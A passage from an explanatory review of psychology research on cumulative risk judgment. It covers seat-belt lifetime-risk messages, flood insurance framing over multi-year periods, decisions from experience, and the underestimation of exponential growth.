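The second experiment used only the fruit problem, with 58 students, and asked about harm at each stage. With a 20% risk per portion, 200 of 1,000 people fall ill after the first portion, 160 more after the second and 128 more after the third, for a total of 488. The 31 students whose questions directed them to the people still unharmed got an average of 6.1 of eight numbers right, compared with 4.3 for the other 27. Of the 38 students who used the right method, 13 made an arithmetic error. Another 12 students added the same 200 people each time and got 600,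 while 4 kept the number at 200. In this sample, more people used a method that overestimates the risk than one that underestimates it.

McCloy and colleagues wrote a computer program to show how small faults in the correct method could produce the wrong ones. The correct method repeats two steps, calculating how many of the remaining people suffer harm and then subtracting them. For the fruit, this leaves 800, 640 and 512 people unharmed. If the program repeats only the subtraction, it subtracts the original 200 each time and leaves 800, 600 and 400. If it also fails to update the number remaining, it subtracts 200 from 1,000 each time and always leaves 800. On this account, people who greatly underestimate the risk and people who overestimate it may both be using methods close to the correct one.

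But some of the improvement may have come from clearer questions. The questions about the second and third years included a reminder that the yearly chance of escaping infection was 70%. When the question was about people who had escaped infection in the first year, the reminder made clear that the same 70% applied to them, meaning the years were independent. When the question was about two years together, participants could have taken the 70% as the chance for both years and so kept the number constant.

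All the groups did much better than people in earlier research, which McCloy and colleagues attribute to the step-by-step questions and whole numbers. The experiments had no group that simply estimated the three-year risk, so they can't show how much each of these changes helped. There doesn't seem to be a published replication. The method also gets tedious over long periods, such as when following a thousand homes through fifty years by hand.

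### Lack of insight or lack of arithmetic

People might misjudge cumulative risk because they don't understand how risks combine, or they might understand this well enough but be unable to do the multiplication. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, tried to separate these explanations in three experiments with 116 students in Uppsala.

Juslin and colleagues' main task described a whisky production line with four steps, each with its own chance of an error. Students judged the chance of at least one error in the finished product or, if they were given the chance that each step was error-free, the chance of no error at all. They were told that an error at one step did not affect the chance of an error at another, so nobody could defend a wrong answer by assuming that errors tended to occur together, as they could in Doyle's problem.

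Suppose the four risks are 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%. The correct total is 7.8%. Adding them gives 8%, while averaging them gives 2%. Before getting feedback, students in the first experiment tended to make the errors that averaging would produce. They underestimated the chance of at least one error and overestimated the chance of none. Averaging could also explain why some of Doyle's participants kept the yearly figure, since the average of fifty yearly risks of 0.5% is 0.5%.

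The students then judged 60 examples and saw the correct answer after each one. Their typical error dropped from 23 percentage points to 9. They also did well with risks lower than any they had practised on, so they had not just memorised the examples. But most of those who judged the chance of at least one error had not learned to multiply. They seem to have added the risks and then adjusted the sum, for instance by reporting about 80% of it. In a comparable task, two students added the risks but never gave an answer above about 70%, apparently because no correct answer in training had been higher.

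Juslin and colleagues gave half of the students in this experiment a task with the same arithmetic but no chance involved, in which they judged the concentration of a substance in the blood from the levels of four viruses. Multiplication explained students' answers better than addition or averaging only when they judged the chance of an error-free product from the chances of error-free steps. Some students apparently knew to multiply the probabilities of independent successes but didn't think to multiply when the numbers were about blood.

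The second experiment made the rule easier to spot by including products with only one or two risky steps, since it is fairly easy to see that two steps at 90% each give 81%. This time, multiplication fitted the students' first answers, given before any feedback, about as well as addition or averaging did. Juslin and colleagues take this as a sign that people understand that risks interact, even if they can't work out the result. The evidence is indirect, because adding and multiplying give such closely related answers that it is hard to tell which method a person used.

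In the third experiment, 12 of the 36 students worked with a risk score instead of a probability:

score = −100 × log₂(1 − p)

The scale turns multiplication into addition, so the total score for several steps is the sum of their scores. A 50% risk has a score of 100, and two independent 50% risks have a combined score of 200, which corresponds to 75%. After 30 practice examples, students who used the scores were almost perfect. Students who saw ordinary probabilities, or coloured bars showing the same risks, also improved but still made systematic errors. Juslin and colleagues conclude that multiplication is the main obstacle.

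However, people can add up scores without understanding the risk. The house in Doyle's problem has a yearly score of 0.72, which adds up to 36 over fifty years. A homeowner could easily work that out without knowing that 36 means a 22% chance of damage, and the students in Uppsala never had to convert their totals back into probabilities.

The whisky task also made the problem easier by showing all four steps at once, so nobody could overlook that there were several risks to combine. Doyle's participants saw one yearly figure and had to realize for themselves that it applied every year. Between 16% and 50% of them didn't get even the direction right, so their difficulty began before any multiplication. The Dublin experiments suggest the same, because most students used the correct method once the questions led them to it, at least with round numbers and only three stages.

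A calculator would therefore help someone who multiplies 0.5% by fifty, but not someone who sees no reason to calculate. That person first needs to see the fifty years as a series, for example by tracking how many homes are still undamaged after each year. People who multiply may hardly need help when the total risk is below about 20%, because their answer is then nearly the same as the correct formula's. Juslin and colleagues point out that this may be good enough when the yearly risk is itself only a rough estimate.

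## Seat belts and the risk of a lifetime of driving

In the 1970s, most American drivers knew that seat belts prevent deaths and injuries, yet few wore them. In their 1978 paper *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested that these drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. They estimated that about one trip in 3.5 million ended in death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury, meaning an injury that lasted beyond the day of the accident.

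The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. If trips are independent and equally risky, the lifetime risks are:

- death: 1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%
- at least one disabling injury: 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 33%

The second figure is rough, because Slovic and colleagues estimated the injury rate by multiplying the death rate by about 40.

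Doyle's participants had to answer a question about fifty years, and many answered it badly. Nobody asks drivers such a question, and they only have to decide whether to wear a belt on the next trip.

### What drivers learn from safe trips

On each safe trip, a driver who leaves the belt off saves a little effort and loses nothing, while one who buckles up has the inconvenience and no visible benefit. People tend to repeat actions that bring rewards and drop those that don't, so Slovic and colleagues expected safe trips to discourage belt use. Peace of mind might count as a reward for buckling up, but they thought it was weak and hard to enjoy while driving.

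Few drivers have an experience that would teach them otherwise. At a risk of 1 in 100,000 per trip, 92% of drivers get through ten years, or 8,000 trips, without a disabling injury. If the risk were a tenth of that, 99% would. Ten safe years are therefore weak evidence that driving without a belt is safe enough, even though the belt made no difference on any of those trips.

Drivers could learn from other people's accidents, but most don't think of themselves as typical. Slovic and colleagues cite research from several countries in which 75% to 90% of drivers considered themselves better than average. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) add in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* that even people who speed and tailgate make trip after trip without a mishap, and may take this as proof of their skill.

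### Insurance against unlikely losses

People can't worry about everything, and the obvious risks to ignore are those close to zero. Slovic and colleagues give falling lifts, bursting dams and exploding televisions as examples. They thought many drivers put car accidents in the same category.

Their evidence came from an earlier experiment in which people played an elaborate game about managing a farm. Among other decisions, players chose whether to insure against each of five natural hazards:

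| Chance of loss | Size of loss | Price of insurance | Players who insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | $500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | $500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | $500 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | $500 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | $500 | 73% |

Each loss multiplied by its probability came to $495, so every policy cost $5 more than it paid out on average. Only a third of players insured against the largest loss, which would have meant losing the farm, while nearly three-quarters insured against the smallest. Traditional economic theory assumes instead that people most want insurance against rare losses they couldn't bear.

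Slovic and colleagues suggest that players may have ignored the unlikely hazards, or may have treated insurance as an investment and preferred policies that were likely to pay out. Ignoring small risks can't be the whole explanation, because far fewer players insured at a 10% chance than at 25%, and hardly anyone would treat 10% as zero. The preference for a likely payout explains that difference better.

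Under both explanations, a driver would also be less likely to wear a belt. The least likely hazard in the game was still 200 times as likely as a disabling injury on a single trip, and drivers almost never need the belt.

### Showing people the lifetime figures

If drivers ignore the risk because it is small on each trip, showing them the risk over a lifetime might change their minds. Slovic and colleagues tested this on 79 people, mostly students, recruited through an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. They randomly assigned 41 to read the risks of death and injury for a single trip and the other 38 to read the risks for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Beforehand, the two groups had similar views of how well seat belts work and reported wearing them about equally often.

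| | Single-trip figures | Lifetime figures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to change their belt use | 10% | 39% (all expecting to use belts more) |
| Favoured mandatory protection (belts or air bags) | 54% | 78% |

However, each set of figures came with a persuasive statement. People given the single-trip figures also read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", while those given the lifetime figures read that it was "quite important". The second group may have been responding to the advice as much as to the figures, and the experiment can't separate the two because no group read the figures alone. There was also no group that read nothing, so some of the gap in support for mandatory protection could be due to the single-trip statement lowering support.

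The lifetime statement's claim that the effort of wearing a belt was "likely to be repaid" also went further than the figures justified. With a 33% risk, two-thirds of people never have a disabling injury in fifty years of driving. A belt may still be well worth wearing, just as insurance can be worth buying for someone who never makes a claim.

Everyone later saw both sets of figures with their statements, and 80% found the lifetime argument more convincing. Slovic and colleagues called the study promising but warned that the new attitudes might not survive thousands more safe trips. They also measured only what people expected to do, not whether anyone wore a belt.

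### A test of broadcast messages

The US Department of Transportation paid for a larger test, which Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, ran with 285 people aged 18 to 23. They wrote a message for television and radio in which an announcer told drivers that they would make more than 45,000 trips in their lives and that one in three of them would be seriously injured. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups of about 36:

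- Four groups saw or heard a version of this message three times in one session.
- A fifth, the "saturation" group, got all four versions and then phoned in 16 times over the next month to hear the message again.
- A sixth watched a film about people who had survived crashes because they wore belts.
- A seventh watched a film about drunk driving that didn't mention belts.
- The eighth got no message.

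Participants filled in a questionnaire before the message, immediately after it and a month later. For each question, Schwalm and Slovic subtracted the share of people whose answers had become less favourable to safety from the share whose answers had become more favourable. After a month, the differences in percentage points were:

| | Lifetime message (four groups) | Saturation | Belt film | Drunk-driving film | No message |
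|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about being hurt or killed | +2 | +35 | +9 | −19 | −20 |
| Rejecting the view that accidents are too unlikely to bother with belts | +4 | +12 | −6 | −11 | 0 |
| Self-reported belt use | +15 | +28 | +6 | +14 | −2 |

**Attitudes** changed less than the first experiment would suggest. The groups differed significantly in their concern about accidents, both immediately and after a month. But the four ordinary lifetime groups were hardly more concerned after a month than at the start, and they were more concerned than the no-message group mainly because that group's concern fell. The differences in the second row, which tests the lifetime argument more directly, were not statistically significant at either time. Opinions of how well belts work did differ significantly after a month, although the message was mainly about the chance of an accident.

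The earlier result on mandatory protection didn't clearly hold up either. Support for fining people who don't wear belts fell in every group over the month. Support for requiring air bags or automatic belts rose somewhat in the saturation and drunk-driving groups but barely changed in the others.

**Self-reported use** differed significantly between the groups. More people reported an increase after the lifetime message than after no message, but the result for the ordinary lifetime groups was almost the same as for the drunk-driving film group. When asked whether their message had made them use belts more, at least for a while, 42% of people in the ordinary lifetime groups said yes, as did 42% in the film group and 74% in the saturation group. The overall difference between groups on this question was not significant.

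The saturation group did best on most measures, but it was also the only group to hear its message again during the month. Schwalm and Slovic accept that repetition might have helped the other groups too. They doubt that repetition explains the saturation group's larger immediate changes, and suggest that hearing four different versions held people's attention.

**Observed use** showed a different result. An observer posing as a parking attendant at the research site secretly noted whether participants were wearing belts when they arrived and left. Belt use doubled from 14% at the first arrival to 29% at the last departure, but Schwalm and Slovic could not attribute the increase to any message. The largest rise, from 6% to 30%, was in the group that got no message. Belt use in the saturation group rose from 9% to 26%. The study gives no evidence that the lifetime message had an effect, though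 with about 35 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate one.

Participants may have put on seat belts because they noticed what the attendant was doing. To check, Schwalm and Slovic had another 30 people drive to the site and fill in a questionnaire about video games. One arrived wearing a belt, and none of the other 29 put one on to leave. If the attendant alone had caused the increase in belt use in the no-message group during its first visit, about five of the 29 should have put one on.

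The driving questionnaire may have had more influence. It asked every group, including the one with no message, how many people in 1,000 would be seriously injured or killed in a lifetime of driving. So the no-message group had also thought about the whole series of trips, which makes it a poor comparison for testing the effect of thinking that way. Schwalm and Slovic suggest that young people may respond better when they draw their own conclusions about the risk. But a participant who had just answered several pages of questions about seat belts might also have buckled up because it seemed expected.

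A month later, 87% of people in the ordinary lifetime groups still remembered that one in three would be injured, so forgetting doesn't explain the weak effect of the message. There is no sign that knowing this risk made them wear belts more than other participants did.

In their 1985 paper, Slovic and colleagues nevertheless cite this study as suggesting that such messages "can increase actual seat belt use". The self-reports give that claim some support, but the observations don't.

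### Whether the number of trips should matter

In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) call making each choice in isolation "narrow bracketing". They argue that considering choices together, or "broad bracketing", generally leads to better decisions because people can take all the consequences into account.

But for identical trips, it is hard to see why bracketing should change the decision. Suppose the risk of a disabling injury is 1 in 100,000 per trip, a belt halves that risk, and a driver values avoiding the injury at $50,000. The belt is then worth 25 cents a trip. If the driver would pay 5 cents to avoid the effort of buckling up, wearing the belt is worthwhile. Over 40,000 trips, the benefit is $10,000 and the effort costs $2,000, so the answer is the same. If the driver would pay $1 a trip to avoid the effort, the belt would not be worth wearing for one trip or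 for a lifetime of them.

A seat belt is worth wearing on one trip if the expected benefit is greater than the effort of buckling up. Over n identical trips, both are multiplied by n, so the comparison doesn't change. The lifetime figures look more alarming because they multiply the risk by 40,000 but count the effort only once. At five seconds a trip, buckling up takes 56 hours over a lifetime.

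If wearing a seat belt is worth the effort over a lifetime, drivers who leave it off are making a mistake on the first trip. Slovic and colleagues thought people value their lives so highly that even a tiny chance of saving them should outweigh the effort of buckling up.

The best reply is that people may treat a very small probability as zero. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, describe such probabilities as falling below a person's "threshold level of concern". A driver who ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000 would treat the risk of injury on one trip as zero, so the belt would seem to have no benefit and not be worth even the slightest effort. Adding up 40,000 such trips still gives zero. But the same driver would notice the risk over one year, about 0.8%, and would then consider the benefit of the belt.

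So the number of trips can matter to someone who ignores small risks, but not to someone who weighs every risk exactly. In experiments with real payments, Chaudhry and colleagues found that people chose protection more often when they saw the risk over a longer period.

That is a good reason to show people a lifetime figure, but they can't tell from it alone whether a precaution is worthwhile. Almost any risk will pass the threshold if the period is long enough. Chicago Booth, a business school, suggests in a summary of the research by Chaudhry and colleagues that insurers could present a 0.1% yearly flood risk as an 18% risk over 200 years, which is far longer than anyone will own a house. A fair comparison uses a period the person will live through and adds up the money and effort the precaution takes over the same period.

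The example also treats all trips as identical, but real trips differ. If buckling up becomes a habit, it takes less effort after the first few weeks, and a driver who considers only the next trip will overlook this. But a lifetime average can hide the difference between a short drive on an empty road and a long one on an icy night. Read and colleagues accept that narrower bracketing is sometimes better.

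### One decision for every trip

If the right choice is the same on most trips, a driver can decide once whether to wear a seat belt. Schwalm and Slovic urged this in their message, which asked people to make "one big decision to buckle up on every car trip". Someone who adopts the rule while thinking about a lifetime of driving doesn't have to keep that perspective in mind afterwards. The risk on the next trip will still seem negligible, and the belt will still be a slight nuisance, but neither is a reason to reconsider the rule.

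Authorities can also impose such a rule. Slovic and colleagues thought that if drivers didn't keep viewing belts favourably, strictly enforced laws or devices that work automatically, such as air bags, might be the only way to protect most people. American carmakers had already tried a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Nearly 30% of drivers named it among the features they liked least in their new car, and Congress ended the requirement to install it.

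A rule that drivers choose for themselves should meet less resistance, but they can abandon it whenever they like. To strengthen the rule, two of the four lifetime versions asked people to promise themselves, "Whenever I ride in a car, I will buckle up." The promise made no consistent difference to attitudes, and many participants disliked it, with comments such as "sophomoric" and "Boy Scout-ish". The versions without the promise also urged people to make one big decision, so the comparison tested whether the promise helps, not whether the rule does.

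## Flood insurance and the effect of years without a flood

A driver can decide once to wear a seat belt on every trip, but a homeowner has to decide every year whether to renew flood insurance, nearly always after another year without a flood.

A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, but the name makes it sound as if it comes once a century. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, and the chance of two or more is nearly 4%. Yet a house with this risk also has a 37% chance of going a hundred years without such a flood.

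Many people at risk of flooding have no flood insurance. When Hurricane Harvey struck Texas and Louisiana in 2017, only 17% of the most affected residents had it, according to Chicago Booth. The rest may have underestimated the risk, but they may also have found insurance too expensive or counted on government help.

People who do buy flood insurance tend to buy a lot of it. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) studied the policies of more than 100,000 households. 77% of the households chose enough cover to replace the whole house, and over 94% chose one of the two lowest of six deductibles (the part of a loss that the owner pays). Under standard economic theory, only extremely cautious people would make these choices. The buyers may instead overestimate the chance of a flood.

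### Two ways to misjudge the risk

In *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices* (2019), De La Maza, Davis and colleagues asked people to judge the cumulative risk of flooding. One group severely underestimated it, and another moderately overestimated it.

Such a split would arise if some people kept the yearly figure and others multiplied it by the number of years. For a 100-year flood over thirty years, the first method gives 1% and the second gives 30%, while the true risk is 26%.

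*Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, by De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues, is a conference abstract about the same research. In an online survey, participants judged cumulative risks and made choices about insurance, with the order of the two tasks randomized. People who underestimated the cumulative risk made riskier choices.

That link alone doesn't prove that low estimates cause risky choices, since people who like taking risks may also be more willing to believe that a flood is unlikely. But De La Maza and colleagues also found that stating the cumulative risk improved both people's estimates and their choices, as one would expect if the estimates affected their choices. They recommend stating the cumulative risk as a cheap alternative to giving only the yearly risk.

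### What people learn from dry years

A homeowner who reads the cumulative figure when buying the house then has years of personal experience to weigh against it. When people choose based on outcomes they have lived through or sampled, rather than on stated probabilities, psychologists call it a "decision from experience". Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev compared the two kinds of decision in an influential 2004 paper, and *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) draws on the large body of research that followed.

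In a typical experiment, a computer shows two buttons, and each click draws a payoff from a distribution that the participant doesn't know. Participants click as often as they like for free and then make one final choice. Other people read the odds and choose. In one problem, the options are a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds accept the certain loss, but most who learn by clicking take the gamble, as if the large loss were rarer than it is.

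One reason is that small samples often contain no rare events. Someone who clicks the risky button five times has a 59% chance of never seeing the large loss. If an event has a 1% chance, 82% of people will see none in 20 trials. The other 18% will see at least one, which makes the event look at least five times as common as it is. The samples are right on average, but they lead most people to underestimate the risk and a minority to greatly overestimate it.

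Hertwig and Wulff report that for events with a probability of 5% or less, the share of choices consistent with underweighting the event was 13.3 percentage points higher among people who learned the odds by sampling outcomes than among people who read them. One cause is that a sample can happen to contain too few of the rare events, but even people with a great deal of experience may rely on a few recent or memorable episodes when they choose.

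Experience can also make people too cautious. Someone who suffers badly the first time they try something may avoid it from then on, and so never find out that the bad outcome was unusual. This caution can fade if they keep facing the risk. Young drivers in one study drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe collision, but took more risks again in the third month. Caution after a flood can take much longer to fade. Research on 1,300 settlements, which Hertwig and Wulff also cite, found that "respect for floods waned in the second generation", when people moved back towards the river.

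Hertwig and Wulff use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate how much a run of safe periods should reassure someone who starts out knowing nothing about a risk. After n safe periods in a row, the rule puts the chance of harm in the next one at 1/(n + 2). They apply it to the nearly 800,000 people who live in the danger zone around Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. By this rule, a resident who has lived there for 20 years, or about 7,300 days, can be almost certain that tomorrow will be safe.

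The same reasoning is less reassuring over a longer period. After n safe days, the chance that the next m days will all be safe is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the resident has only about a 50% chance of another 20 years without an eruption. For a homeowner who has had 30 dry years and knows nothing else, the rule gives a 3% chance of a flood next year, three times the 1% annual risk of a 100-year flood. The rule is crude because it ignores what people usually know about local volcanoes and rivers. But it suggests that a few decades without a disaster are not a good reason to ignore the risk.

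### Whether the thirty-year figure survives experience

Hertwig and Wulff conclude that people often give more weight to their own experience than to a description of a risk, and that a warning influences them less if it comes after safe experiences than before. If so, a homeowner who reads that the 30-year risk of a flood is 26% might buy insurance at first, then lose interest after several years without a flood.

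Earlier research on such figures had mostly measured how dangerous people thought a flood was. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher found in 2006 that people perceived more danger when they read the risk over thirty years rather than one. Chaudhry and colleagues, who ran the six experiments that found an effect of showing risk over a longer period, wanted to know whether people would also pay for protection and keep paying for it.

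In each round, participants had $95 and could either pay 45 cents or take a 1% chance of losing $45. (Some experiments used other amounts, and in the last one participants had $9.50.) The payment equalled the average loss, so only a dislike of risk gave people a reason to pay. All but the last experiment had 15 rounds, though participants knew only that there would be fewer than 25. One person in a hundred received real money based on a randomly chosen round.

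Some participants read that the chance of a loss was 1% per round, and others that the chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds was 26%. After each round, everyone learned whether the loss had occurred, even if they had paid to avoid it. In most of the experiments, the researchers arranged for some groups to see a loss in a particular round and others to see none. The table shows the effect of giving participants the 30-round figure, as measured in the first round.

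| Experiment | Setting | People in the analysis | Increase in the share who paid for protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gamble without a story | 1,076 | 11.7 points |
| 2 | Flood insurance | 2,076 | 15.2 points |
| 3 | Flood insurance, with earnings carried over between rounds | 1,051 | 12.5 points |
| 4 | Flood insurance, with people from flood-prone counties | 1,019 | 5.7 points |
| 5 | As in experiment 3, but with no floods | 1,081 | 17.3 points |

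The effect was smallest among people from flood-prone counties, perhaps because 72% of them bought insurance even when they saw only the yearly figure. About 62% did so in experiments 2 and 3. Most participants were willing to insure against a 1% risk, unlike most of Harvey's victims, but they had just received the money, and the insurance was cheaper than real policies usually are.

The gap between people who saw the 30-round figure and those who saw the one-round figure generally stayed about the same over the 15 rounds. In the first experiment, the share who paid for protection fell with experience in both groups, by about 1 percentage point per round, or 14 points by the last round. This was slightly more than the 30-round figure had added, so by the end, people who had read "26%" were paying about as often as people who had read "1%" did at the start. The share did not fall this way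 in experiment 5.

The main exception came in experiment 4, where some people saw a flood in the fourth round. In the next round, those shown the 30-year figure were 2 points less likely to insure than those shown the yearly figure. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that insured people tended to drop their cover after the flood, while uninsured people tended to take it out. The 30-year figure had led more people to insure, so more people in that group had cover to drop. The advantage of the 30-year figure returned after round 11.

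People who cancelled their insurance straight after a flood may have believed that another flood was unlikely so soon, which is a form of the gambler's fallacy. If the years are independent, the risk is the same as before.

Fifteen rounds on a computer take only minutes, so they are also a weak test of whether the effect lasts. A homeowner has a year between decisions and could forget the figure in that time.

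Greater willingness to insure does not always mean a better decision. In experiment 3, some people faced a premium of nearly three times the average loss. The higher price reduced purchases by 9.7 points, but the 30-year figure increased them by about as much as it did at the fair price. The figure seems to have made people keener on insurance whether or not it was good value, though a very cautious person might reasonably pay the higher premium.

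### Choosing the period

A period much shorter than thirty years may be enough, although thirty is a natural choice because many mortgages last that long. In experiment 5, people saw the risk for one, five, ten, thirty or two hundred years. The risk was 5% over five years and 87% over two hundred, yet all four longer periods increased first-round purchases by 14 to 17 points compared with the one-year figure, with no reliable difference between them.

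People might have been weighing the size of the risk against the length of time it covered. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this in experiment 6 by varying the two separately. They told 2,303 people that the chance of at least one flood was 1%, 10%, 26%, 63% or 87%, over either ten years or two hundred.

People were more likely to buy insurance when the stated risk was higher. When the risk was stated for a ten-year period, fewer than 40% bought insurance at 1%, compared with more than 55% at 10%. The length of the period mattered much less than it should have. A 26% risk over ten years is about 3% a year, but over two hundred years it is only 0.15% a year. People bought insurance about equally often in both cases, although the yearly risk was twenty times as high in the first.

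Participants took some account of the period when the stated probability was large. With a 200-year period, raising the stated risk from 1% to 63% increased purchases by 21 points, about half as much as with a ten-year period. But the difference between the periods was statistically significant only at 63%. An insurance seller can therefore make a small risk more persuasive by stating it over a long period, and many buyers won't correct for it.

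The obvious safeguard is to show people both the 1-year and 30-year risks, as experiment 4 did for some participants. On average, across all rounds, these participants bought insurance 3 points more often than people who saw only the 1-year risk and 2.2 points less often than people who saw only the 30-year risk. The 30-year figure may have misled some people and informed others. However, the differences are small, and the researchers calculated them only after seeing the data.

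Showing people the risk over a short period can also mislead them, because some seem to think they are safe once the period ends. In experiment 5, purchases dipped in the sixth round among people who had seen the five-year risk, and in the eleventh among those who had seen the ten-year risk. In fact, the five-year risk is 5% again for the next five years.

### When summaries encourage risk

Information about risk can also make people less cautious. Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) found in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* that when the danger was rare, people took more risks if they regularly saw summaries of what had just happened.

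Participants chose buttons on a grid with a safe area and a risky area, each containing 130 buttons. A press in the safe area usually cost 2 pence, with a 0.5% chance of costing 8 pence. A press in the risky area usually cost 1 penny, with a 0.5% chance of costing £2. The average cost per press was about the same in both areas. The odds stayed on the screen throughout.

Eighty-nine students at the University of Essex made 200 choices each. One group saw only the results of the buttons they pressed. A second group also saw, after every second choice, what all 130 buttons in each area would have paid. A third group saw the result of one random button from each area instead of all 130. Students who saw the results for all the buttons chose the risky area 34% more often than those who saw only their own results, and students who saw the random results chose it 39% more often. When losses in the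 risky area were small and frequent, the extra information made no significant difference.

Two further experiments at Indiana University found effects in the same direction, but the evidence was weaker. Participants started far from the risky area and got extra information only about that area. Full summaries increased risky choices by 22% among 93 students, and by 16% among 70 students in a version where the large loss was $3, which made the risky area about a quarter more expensive on average. The overall differences between groups were not statistically significant in either experiment, and were borderline when Yechiam and colleagues combined the data.

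These results are evidence against the idea that people underestimate rare events only because they haven't seen enough of them, since the summaries gave people far more evidence, and it was accurate. Yechiam and colleagues suggest that people judge an option by how often it turns out better and give too little weight to how much they lose when it doesn't. The risky area was cheaper on 199 presses out of 200. Just over half of the full summaries would contain no large loss, and a summary with one would still contain 129 buttons that cost only a penny.

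Accurate information about a rare loss made people more cautious in one set of experiments and bolder in the other, but people received different information in each. For a 100-year flood, the cumulative figure is a 26% chance that a particular house will flood within thirty years. A yearly bulletin about 130 such houses would typically report that one had flooded and 129 had stayed dry. Most of the people in the bulletin would therefore have saved money by not insuring that year.

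Counting good outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because even over thirty years a house is more likely to stay dry than to flood, and the five-year figure of 5% was enough to change people's choices. Whether people see any possibility of loss may also matter. The Essex students took slightly less risk after a summary that included a large loss, but whether it included one or several made no difference, so they seem to have distinguished mainly between none and some. A cumulative figure always presents the flood as something that may happen, whereas many summaries contain no loss. This difference could reconcile the two results, but neither set of experiments compared the two kinds of information directly.

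Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Yechiam and colleagues cite research finding that, after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, people who insured their homes lowered their estimates of the risk as information about earthquakes became public. The usual explanation is that they had overestimated the risk before. If so, the information made their estimates more accurate.

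### Explaining where the number comes from

A cumulative figure may also fail because people don't believe it. Someone who knows that 4% of the population has a disease may doubt that a dinner for ten carries a 40% risk. *Narrative visualizations* tested whether it helps to show step by step how such a figure arises.

The first experiment took place the day before Thanksgiving in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers randomly assigned 1,592 Americans to see one of four things:

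- a bar graph with the 40% figure
- a series of pictures that explained the figure in steps
- a personal story about catching COVID-19 at a holiday dinner
- the bar graph with part of the story

The analysis covered the 532 people who planned to eat with someone from outside their household. Those who saw only the bar graph raised their estimate of the risk by about 8 percentage points on average, but their concern about infection fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Concern didn't change reliably among people who saw the step-by-step pictures. So people can raise their estimate of a risk and still become less worried about it, perhaps because they had expected something worse or because they didn't trust the source.

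None of this had a detectable effect on behaviour. When 407 of these people were surveyed again several weeks later, the groups didn't differ significantly in how many said they had changed their Thanksgiving plans, or in how many intended to spend the December holidays with others.

The second experiment, in early 2022, used an imaginary disease and replaced the bar graph with a picture made of small icons. The picture alone did not reduce concern, so the drop in the first experiment may have been due to the graph, the real pandemic or chance. Compared with the single picture, the step-by-step version raised people's trust in the data by about 9 points out of 100 and their rating of their own understanding by about 12. The researchers' analysis suggests that better understanding increased trust, which in turn increased concern, but concern rose by less than 1 point through this route.

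People rated their own understanding, but nobody tested whether they could work out the risk for a different dinner. The researchers' figure of 40%, which is ten times the 4% chance for one guest, was also too high. If the guests' infections are independent, the chance that at least one of ten has the disease is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%. Infections often spread within households, so even 34% may be too high for a family dinner.

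## Underestimating exponential growth in epidemics

Multiplying 4% by ten overestimates the risk of a dinner for ten, but the 4% itself can change quickly. Early in an epidemic, the share of people with the disease may double every few days. Someone who expects it to rise by the same amount each week will underestimate the risk of a dinner next month. Thinking in straight lines therefore leads to opposite errors:

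| | Straight line | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, doubling every three days, after 15 days | 600 | 3,200 |
| 5% risk per exposure, after 20 exposures | 100% | 64% |

In the first three days, the number of cases rises from 100 to 200. Adding 100 every three days would give 600 cases after 15 days, but new cases cause further cases, so the next four three-day periods add 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, for a total of 3,200. Cumulative risk, by contrast, grows more slowly with each exposure, because fewer people are left unharmed. Of 1,000 people who face a 5% risk at each exposure, the first exposure harms 50 and the twentieth only about 19 more.

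One inequality covers both cases. For any whole number n from 1 upwards and any x from −1 upwards:

(1 + x)ⁿ ≥ 1 + nx

The left side is repeated multiplication and the right side is the straight line. For the epidemic, x is 1 (a rise of 100% every three days) and n is 5, which gives 32 on the left and 6 on the right. For the repeated risk, x is −0.05 and n is 20, which gives 0.36 on the left and 0 on the right. These are shares of people still unharmed. The straight line is too low in both cases, so it underestimates the epidemic's growth but overestimates the risk, because it underestimates how many people remain unharmed.

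People who estimate a fifty-year flood risk by multiplying the yearly risk by fifty may be making the same mistake as people who underestimate an epidemic. People who give the yearly risk as the fifty-year risk are making a different mistake.

An epidemic can involve both kinds of compounding at once. Suppose a person's daily chance of infection starts at 0.01% and doubles every three days, along with the number of cases. Their chance of catching the disease within 30 days is then about 33%, compared with 0.3% if the daily risk stayed at 0.01%.

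### Continuing a series of numbers

*Misperception of exponential growth* (Wagenaar and Sagaria, 1975) seems to be the first published psychological experiment on this error. Participants continued series of numbers or graphs by intuition. One series grew by a factor of e, about 2.7, each year, so its first five values were roughly 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. At that rate, the value for 1979, the tenth year, would be about 22,000, but 90 per cent of participants gave less than half of that.

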